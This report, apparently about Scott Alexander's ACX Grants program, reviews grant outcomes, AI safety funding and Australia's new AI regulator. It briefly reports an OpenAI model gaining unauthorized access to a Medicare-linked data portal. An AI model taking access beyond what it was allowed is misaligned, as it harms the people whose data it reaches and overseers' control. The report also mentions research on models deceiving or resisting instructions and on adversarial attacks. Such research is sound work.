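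The more obvious cause of the 2026 regulator is an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new rules as the government's response to that incident, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions a string of hacking incidents at AI companies. Years of advocacy may have made officials readier to act, but there is no public evidence that Good Ancestors wrote or secured the planned rules, which are the kind Alexander had hoped a medium-sized country would impose.

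Some outside evidence suggests that people take Good Ancestors seriously. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names it among the Australian contributors to that report. In the trade press, Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) covered the group's survey of 139 specialists on the new institute, who liked the chance to do bold work but feared that red tape would keep good people away. Gradient Institute, another Australian charity, also claims in its *Impact Report 2025* to have shaped national AI guidance, and it now works with the new institute on the risks of many AI agents interacting.

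Lobbying can be worth its cost even if it only slightly raises the chance of a policy. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026), a member of the Australian parliament, proposes spending $100 million a year on the institute. If a year of work on that scale were worth what it cost, a group that made it one percentage point more likely would have produced $1 million of expected value, several times what Alexander paid. But nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance of a government decision, and if the true figure is a tenth of a point, the grants were worth less than they cost. Alexander guessed, without giving a method, that the group had moved Australia's attitude to AI risk from a 50th-percentile outcome to a 60th.

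### Grantees who moved into AI safety

The first round's largest contribution to AI safety research came from a $100,000 grant to Michael Sklar, a statistician at Stanford, to write software that would help the US Food and Drug Administration check unusual designs for drug trials. By late 2022 he had additional funding from FTX and two or three people working full time. The team eventually made its method about ten million times more efficient, and American and European regulators encouraged it to submit the software's results as a supplementary analysis.

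Then OpenAI released GPT-4, and the team concluded that powerful AI was coming sooner than it had thought. It renamed itself Confirm Labs and turned to AI safety, studying adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (how models work inside). Sklar and a colleague later worked at Anthropic on a paper about the internal workings of language models, and by June 2025 Sklar had returned to open research. Alexander approved of the switch to AI safety but wondered what the original project might have become. Sklar expected AI to be able to write that kind of trial software by 2030 anyway.

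It is hard to say how much of this is due to the grant. The money helped form a capable team, but GPT-4 led the team to change direction, and FTX and Anthropic paid for some of what followed. Even if the grant counts as a success for AI safety, nobody finished the drug-regulation project it funded.

The doctoral student who received $5,000 for job interviews had an offer from a top university within a year, and in 2025 was leading AI safety research as a professor. The universities were already paying part of the travel costs, so the student might have got a job without Alexander's help. If the grant raised the chance of getting a job by ten percentage points, Alexander paid the equivalent of $50,000 for each additional professor, or $500,000 if it raised the chance by only one point. Even $500,000 might be reasonable for a whole academic career in a small field.

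In 2022 De Leo said he was 90% sure that filling in the application form was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do", and he had an internship at an incubator for AI charities. He did not reply in 2025, but Alexander found that De Leo was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.

Two more grants led people to the field indirectly. An anonymous candidate who received $10,000 for a political career lost the election and now works on AI policy at a well-regarded think tank. RaDVaC received $100,000 to develop open-source vaccines, but that work has mostly stopped, and several of its members have also moved to AI safety. The field was growing quickly in these years and hiring people from many other fields, so some of these people would surely have joined it without a grant.

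### Training, journalism and forecasting

The second round's AI grants are harder to judge because two of the three organizations besides Good Ancestors sent no update. Apart Research publishes its own impact figures, which Alexander linked to in June 2025, when he said the group seemed to need money urgently. By then, the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists had finished its first class of seven fellows and was working on a second, but Alexander could not find the specific Tarbell program he had funded.

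Alexander reported that the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop had gone well, but his grant was for the participants' later research. Manifund now lists the organizers' seed fund as a completed project, but that doesn't show whether the research was any good.

The forecasting grants did worse, apart from Manifold's. Nuño Sempere spent part of his grant on a developer who greatly improved Metaforecast, then left for another forecasting job. Sempere later added dashboards, which few people used. By 2025 he found the site a burden to maintain and recommended a competitor whose maintainer had more energy. Nikos Bosse had stalled on the wiki by late 2022. Nathan Young won much larger grants for a platform that generates forecasting questions and, with Alexander's approval, put the ACX project aside. The anonymous adviser who was to teach forecasting to EU policymakers abandoned the original plan,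 but joined a think tank with the same aim and had been giving workshops for two months when Alexander wrote.

The three failed projects, the wiki, the questions and Metaforecast, cost only $20,000 together, as much as Manifold alone. Their common weakness was short-term funding, since a search engine or a wiki needs someone to maintain it for years and a single grant of $5,000 or $10,000 pays for a few months. Their founders had other options and left for better-funded work, in some cases still in forecasting.

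### The $10 million estimate

In the 2025 report, Alexander asked whether the results were worth the roughly $3 million that the two rounds had cost. He began with the start-ups that had grown out of his grants, which he valued together at about $50 million. An investor who backs a company at the beginning usually gets about 5% of it, so as an investor he would have held a stake worth $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of his grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so if the other four-fifths had done equally well, they would be worth four times as much, or $10 million.

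Three companies account for the whole $50 million. Manifold had a valuation of $22 million. The $5 million figure for Highway Pharmaceuticals, which is testing drugs on cats, was a cap from a 2022 crowdfunding campaign, the highest valuation at which investors' money would turn into shares. Valuebase, which estimates land values for property taxes, had raised $14 million. Alexander gave that amount as the company's worth in one place, but wrote in a footnote that it implied a valuation in the "mid 9 digits". That would be hundreds of millions, so he presumably meant eight digits. Trevor Klee, the founder of Highway, corrected him in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, saying that companies are usually worth more than they have raised and that Valuebase was probably worth three to five times the $14 million.

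Klee estimates that Valuebase is worth $42 million to $70 million and the three companies together $69 million to $97 million, so Valuebase makes up more than 60% of the total. Alexander had deliberately chosen the low figure of $50 million because the valuations were old and Manifold was struggling to find revenue.

The 5% stake is generous in one respect, since early investors' shares shrink as a company issues new ones. After two further rounds in which new investors each take a fifth of the company, 5% becomes 5% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%. The estimate changes a good deal with these choices:

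| Case | Start-ups | Stake | Charitable grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's figures | $50 million | 5% | $10 million |
| Klee's highest value for Valuebase | $97 million | 5% | $19.4 million |
| Without Valuebase | $27 million | 5% | $5.4 million |
| Without Valuebase, diluted stake | $27 million | 3.2% | $3.5 million |

The charitable grants cost about $2.4 million, less than their estimated value in every row. But every row assumes that charities did as well as start-ups, and the start-ups' valuations don't support that assumption. A share price reflects the profit investors expect, and there is no similar price for Senate testimony or a forecasting wiki. The start-ups' success was also very uneven. About fifteen grants went to would-be companies, and Alexander found no sign that any beyond these three had reached even $1 million. To match them, the charities would need an outlier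 too. Good Ancestors is an obvious candidate, so the calculation again depends on how much credit it deserves for Australian policy.

Alexander treated the $10 million as a sanity check rather than a real estimate. He thought it might be too high because of the outlier, or too low because his grantees were trying to do good and any market value was a side effect.

At GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life, $3 million would have saved about 600 lives. Alexander's list of what his grantees had already achieved included a few dozen to a few hundred lives saved in Nigeria through better care at childbirth, better conditions for 30 million farmed fish, and thousands of jobs in Rwanda and elsewhere. If only human lives already saved are counted, the program did less good than malaria nets would have. A reader who also values the fish, or a small reduction in the risk from AI, could easily conclude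 the opposite. Alexander didn't think the case for continuing was obvious, but he leaned toward another round.

### Alexander's lessons

The lobbying and advocacy groups impressed Alexander most, but he was wary of this because lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians are good at making visitors feel heard. Other grantmakers had also told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from better ones. A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that this argument is nearly impossible to evaluate and can be used against almost anything.

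Alexander was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials had usually done better than small, scrappy projects, with Manifold as the great exception. One reader blamed selection bias. If the same share of applicants in each group are capable, say a fifth, but Alexander recognizes capable people more easily when they have credentials, then his credentialed grantees will succeed more often. The objection is sound, but the lesson is still useful. It suggests that Alexander should find evaluators who can judge unconventional applicants, and that until he does, his grants to them will keep doing worse.

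When a founder has strong credentials, it is also less clear that the project needs Alexander's money. His example was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had Yale and Google on his résumé and already had funding from Open Philanthropy. The founder replied that about 90% of the usual animal-welfare donors would refuse to fund the group because it cooperates with the farming industry. He thought he might have raised the money elsewhere, but only after a long and distracting search.

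Alexander also saw speed as a good sign. He reasoned that everything takes ten times longer than people expect, so only someone who works ten times faster than expected will finish in a reasonable time. He had begun to notice how quickly applicants answered their email. A reader pointed out that the signal would lose its value once applicants knew about it, because anyone can answer an email quickly to get a grant.

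Applicants who wrote clearly had also tended to do well, a conclusion that Alexander, a writer, called self-serving. Another reason for caution is that he learned about most results from the grantees, and someone who writes a persuasive application can probably write a persuasive progress report too. A safer lesson is that when he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting first step, he had almost always been right to worry.

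These lessons don't come from comparing the grantees with the more than 900 people Alexander turned down over the two rounds. A reader suggested writing to ask them how far they had got without his money. If many had succeeded anyway, the grants would have made less difference than the updates suggest. The most useful replies would come from applicants who narrowly missed out, such as the five or six whose grants Alexander cut at the end of the first round, because they most resemble the winners.

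Even that survey would miss projects that people started because of the contest but that didn't win. James Grugett wrote in a comment on the 2025 report that he and his partners would never have built Manifold without the contest. They had finished the first version by the day Alexander told them they had won, so the contest got them started, not the $20,000. Some of the losers may have started projects for the same reason, and a comparison between winners and losers would not count those projects as a result of Alexander's work.

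## The third round and the program's place among small AI safety funders, 2025–2026

Alexander opened the third round in the summer of 2025. He planned for about $1 million, with $200,000 of his own money and a hoped-for $800,000 from donors, who again gave more than he expected. He received 654 applications and funded 42, or 6%, the same rate as in the first round. He published 39 of the awards, which total $1,645,000, including $50,000 for a recipient who had not yet confirmed. The median was $45,000, up from $30,000 in 2024. The largest award, $150,000 to get air purifiers running in schools, exceeded his announced maximum of $100,000.

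Eight of the published awards went to AI or forecasting:

| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors | AI safety policy in Australia | $65,000 |
| David Rozado | Political bias in language models | $50,000 |
| Bengusu Ozcan, Center for Future Generations | Scenarios about advanced AI for EU policymakers | $30,000 |
| Adam Morris | Training models to report how they make decisions | $15,000 |
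| Aaron Silverbook | About 5,000 AI-written novels in which AI goes well | $5,000 |
| Nuño Sempere, Sentinel | Forecasting disasters and planning responses | $50,000 |
| Simon Chen | Automated forecasting | $25,000 |
| Charlie Molthrop | Simpler interfaces for prediction markets | $5,000 |

The five AI awards come to $165,000, or 10% of the published total, and the three forecasting awards to $80,000, or 5%. The AI count excludes projects that only use AI as a tool, such as a voice amplifier for people who can't speak above a whisper and a $24,000 system for screening customers who order synthetic DNA. Without Rozado's work, which is about AI but only partly about safety, the AI share is 7%.

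The LTFF had judged the AI applications in the first round, and Alexander had hoped to leave them to the certificate market in the second. For the third, he had his own AI evaluators, Sydney von Arx, Jake Mendel and Oliver Habryka, who had been one of the LTFF's two evaluators in the first round. The AI researchers Neel Nanda and Alex Turner were among the program's outside consultants. But AI's share of the money, counted the same way and with Good Ancestors included, fell from 15% in 2024 to 10%. Forecasting's share rose from 0.5% to 5%, mostly because of Sentinel.

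### The AI projects

The program asks grantees for updates only every few years, and its last survey came before these awards, so most of what follows describes plans from October 2025.

Morris wants language models to explain their own decisions accurately. He and his collaborators had found some exceptions to the conventional view that they can't. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) changed how a model valued different goods, the model could describe the change, and some evidence suggested that practice improved this ability. His grant funds a benchmark of introspection and experiments in training models to do well on it. If this works, researchers could check a model's account against what they find by examining its internal workings.

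Introspection will be hard to tell from good guessing. Fine-tuning helps, because the researchers know what they changed and can compare the model's report with that change. But a model trained on such questions may only learn what correct answers usually look like. A convincing benchmark would need to test the model on preferences quite unlike those in its training.

Rozado is a professor who measures political bias in chatbots and looks for ways to reduce it, such as different prompts or fine-tuning. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on unusually accurate forecasters, is helping him. One of their questions is whether a model judges a study's methods by the same standard whichever political side the results favor. Alexander's longer-term concern was that if AI systems come to do original economic research, people will need some way to know that politics isn't influencing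 the conclusions. But the question tests consistency, which is easier to measure than accuracy, so a model that wrongly dismisses studies on both sides would pass.

Silverbook's $5,000 grant pays for the computing to generate novels about well-behaved AI, at about a dollar per novel. A language model learns by predicting the next words in text. When a developer later presents it as an AI assistant, it has to predict how an AI would behave, and it may draw on what people have written about AIs. Some critics therefore worry that writing too much about dangerous AI could help bring it about, an effect known as hyperstition. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wrote a skeptical blog post about this idea. They ended it by joking that if the critics were right, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve alignment. Silverbook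 and a co-founder, who were already building a publishing house for AI-written fiction, offered to produce them.

The novels can have an effect only if developers include them in training data, and Alexander was still working on that when he announced the grant. If each novel has 80,000 words, the whole set has 400 million, or 0.004% of a training set of ten trillion words. A better comparison is with the other text about AI, which the novels are supposed to outweigh. They would be much larger relative to that text.

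The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the novels, then compare how often each deceives people or resists instructions. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because that stage could erase the difference. Training a third model on the same number of novels about something else would help show whether any large batch of machine-written fiction has an effect.

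Ozcan's team at the Center for Future Generations writes scenarios about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and explains them to EU policymakers. The scenarios are modeled on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's account of how such systems might arrive. Its reception in the United States had encouraged Alexander. The grant covers office costs and a dashboard of figures to accompany the scenarios. So two of the five AI awards grew out of work by Alexander's own group. He may have understood these projects unusually well as a result, but the connection also made him more inclined to like them.

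The award to Good Ancestors brought Alexander's spending on Australian lobbying to $220,000 over three rounds. He now supported the group both for its work with the Australian government and because Australia is a good base for influencing the small Pacific island nations, which together have many votes at the United Nations. Those votes could help pass an international agreement on AI, but they give little power over AI companies, nearly all of which are based elsewhere.

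### The forecasting projects and conflicts of interest

Sempere, who built Metaforecast with a first-round grant, now runs Sentinel. Its forecasters watch for the beginnings of pandemics, wars and other disasters and work out possible responses. Sentinel is modeled partly on VaccinateCA, a small group of Californians who responded to the state's disorganized COVID vaccine rollout by making a website that showed where to find spare doses.

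Simon Chen's project does what Alexander called the "unfun" work of improving AI forecasters. It combines different models, prompts and settings into coalitions, giving more influence to those with better records. Chen hoped to fund further work by winning forecasting tournaments. A combination tuned to past questions may do worse on new ones, but tournaments would show that quickly. A bigger problem is that AI forecasting has improved so fast that a general-purpose model may soon beat a tuned combination of older ones.

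Molthrop had already made a Twitter bot that posts sudden changes in Manifold's markets. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records a further $2,000 for his interfaces in November 2025. The money came from Austin Chen, who had also evaluated forecasting proposals for Alexander, so it isn't an independent endorsement.

Alexander named only two forecasting evaluators, Chen and Sempere, and Sempere's project received $50,000 of the $80,000 for forecasting. Misha Gurevich, a generalist evaluator and friend of Alexander's, also received $50,000, jointly with two colleagues. Their company makes lamps that kill airborne germs with far-ultraviolet light. Alexander disclosed both conflicts and said an outside funder had helped pay for the two grants.

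This protects the other donors, whose money was less likely to go to Alexander's advisers. It does less for rival applicants. The awards still carry his endorsement, which some earlier grantees had used to attract larger funders, and he didn't say who had judged the two proposals or whether Sempere and Gurevich had stepped aside. An outside funder is also a weak check if it relies on Alexander's opinion. Alexander also told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that he had turned down some good ideas because of complicated conflicts of interest.

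### Equity and certificates

Several earlier grantees had founded valuable companies, and Alexander thought it foolish to give up all of that money. The call for applications therefore announced an experiment in which ACX Grants would make some awards as SAFEs, agreements that give a start-up's funder shares if the company later raises money from investors. Other grantees would promise similar terms in case their project became a company. The program, not Alexander personally, would own the shares and use them to help pay for future rounds. Anyone with a good reason could opt out, including people who were nervous about signing something they didn't understand.

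As with impact certificates, a success helps pay for later projects, but the money comes from ordinary investors instead of charitable funders, so this works only for projects that can make a profit. Good Ancestors, for example, won't have valuable shares to issue even if it succeeds in changing Australian policy.

The call invited people from the 2024 certificate market to request their final payments, and Alexander joked that he had forgotten about them until Austin Chen reminded him. The call did not offer applicants a new certificate market.

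### Comparison with other funders

Alexander's $165,000 is a tiny part of AI safety funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, about 200 times Alexander's amount, most of it for work on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave a single research group, Redwood Research, a $36 million grant.

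Other funders are closer in size to Alexander. Manifund runs a regranting program, which gives chosen individuals budgets to award at their own discretion. It also handles payments for grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that held its first grant round in summer 2026. Manifund names the donor as Anton Makiievskyi, who had also contributed to Alexander's third round. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched the same summer, helps donors choose projects and share the cost.

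| Funder | Recent scale | Size of grants | Who decides | How applicants arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants | $1.6 million in 2025, 10% of it for AI | $5,000–$150,000 | Alexander, advised by volunteers | Short form for blog readers |
| LTFF | $12.2 million, January 2022–April 2023 | $37,000 on average | Fund managers | Open applications |
| Manifund regranting | $2.0 million, April 2025–June 2026 | $50–$200,000 | Each regrantor alone | Public proposals or an invitation |
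| grantmaking.ai | $1 million in 2026 | $5,000–$50,000 | Three reviewers | Mostly public applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in its first round | No fixed range | Each donor, advised by evaluators | Short form, or an evaluator's suggestion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million in 2025 | $16,000–$2.0 million | Tallinn, advised by twelve recommenders | Application rounds |
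| Coefficient Giving | $36 million to Redwood alone | Up to at least $36 million | Specialist staff | Calls for proposals and direct approaches |

The LTFF figures come from Bergal and colleagues and are more than three years old. The fund is still active, though, and planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

The funders also differ in how they treat disagreement. In Tallinn's system, each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do at each organization, and Tallinn estimates how much he values each recommender's choices. Software then calculates the grants from these estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed this system to favor projects that at least one person is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, only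 $46,000 came from the six recommenders in the main group. Regranting goes further, since a regrantor can fund a project without anyone else's agreement. Alexander listens to his evaluators but makes the decision himself, so an unusual project has to excite him.

Lightcone Commons tries to solve the substitution problem that shaped Alexander's first round. Its founders believe every charitable donor wants to go last, because whoever goes first pays for something others might have funded. On the platform, donors who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their total giving in the round. If one is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $30,000 and $10,000 of a $40,000 grant. They also pay a 5% fee, part of which goes to the evaluators. The arrangement is fair to donors who join, but others can still stay out and let them pay.

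With so little money, Alexander mainly adds access to people. Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* divides a grant program into the five things in its title. "Taste" means judging projects well, "dealflow" means hearing about good ones, and "hustle" is the legwork of moving money between people. Alexander supplies much of the taste and does most of the legwork by sending huge numbers of emails. His readers supply the projects and most of the money, and they trust him because of his twenty years of blogging. Manifund thinks charitable funders undervalue dealflow and hustle. It is a partner of ACX Grants and sells help with both, so it has an interest in this argument. But the first round supports the argument, since Alexander found Manifold through his blog and had trouble paying his grantees.

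Manifund also estimates that Alexander himself gave about a quarter of the money. The contributions he announced for the three rounds add up to $700,000, or 15% of the $4.6 million in published awards, so either he gave more than he announced or the estimate is rough. Either way, losing his audience would hurt the program more than losing his money.

The small funders are less independent than they appear in the table. Austin Chen runs Manifund, awards regrants, advises grantmaking.ai and evaluates proposals for Alexander. Nanda has a regranting budget too. Habryka has worked for the LTFF, advised Alexander and founded Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Applicants benefit because one proposal can reach many donors, but if a few well-connected people misjudge a project, several funders may reject it.

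### Whether AI safety still has ample money

In early 2022 Alexander thought AI safety had money to spare, which proved too optimistic when FTX collapsed that November. By 2025 there was more money again, and Tallinn gave well over the $10 million to $20 million that his fund had expected. Even so, Apart Research, one of Alexander's 2024 grantees, appealed for urgent support that June. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave it $115,000, and one of them, Gavin Leech, said that similar groups also struggled to get money from institutions.

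Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees also hope to give, though most of their shares are locked up until spring. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, as Stan reports. AI safety will have to compete for this money with global health, animal welfare and other causes, but even 1% of that $40 billion would be $400 million a year, almost twelve times what Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025.

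*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform's 2026 launch post, argues that the real shortage is of people who can evaluate projects. Large funders take months to decide, and investigating a $20,000 proposal takes them nearly as much effort as investigating a much larger one. They therefore tend to support groups they already know, while a researcher who needs $30,000 may go unfunded. The founders have a product to promote, but Alexander's experience supports their argument. In 2025 he rejected good proposals because he couldn't evaluate them well enough.

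So the view he held in 2022 is becoming right again for large, established groups, but not for small and unfamiliar ones. Among his own AI grantees, Morris might well have found $15,000 elsewhere, since Manifund's regrantors made dozens of grants of that size or smaller for technical research. Another funder seems less likely to have paid for Silverbook's novels. Good Ancestors had few obvious alternatives in 2021 but has more now. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in the autumn of 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Another $65,000 from Alexander would make less difference to Good Ancestors if a funder like that is willing to support it.

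A fall in AI companies' value could reverse all this. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that the estimate from Anthropic's model Claude was 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also had much of their wealth tied to AI. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026), one of Alexander's first forecasting grantees, saw signs of a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022 and asked what people had got wrong the first time.

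Alexander expected to start the next round in late 2026 or early 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. His own contribution comes from cryptocurrency profits that he reinvested in AI stocks, so a crash in AI stocks would reduce his budget and the larger funders' budgets at the same time. In 2025 he thought he could afford about five more rounds at the same rate.
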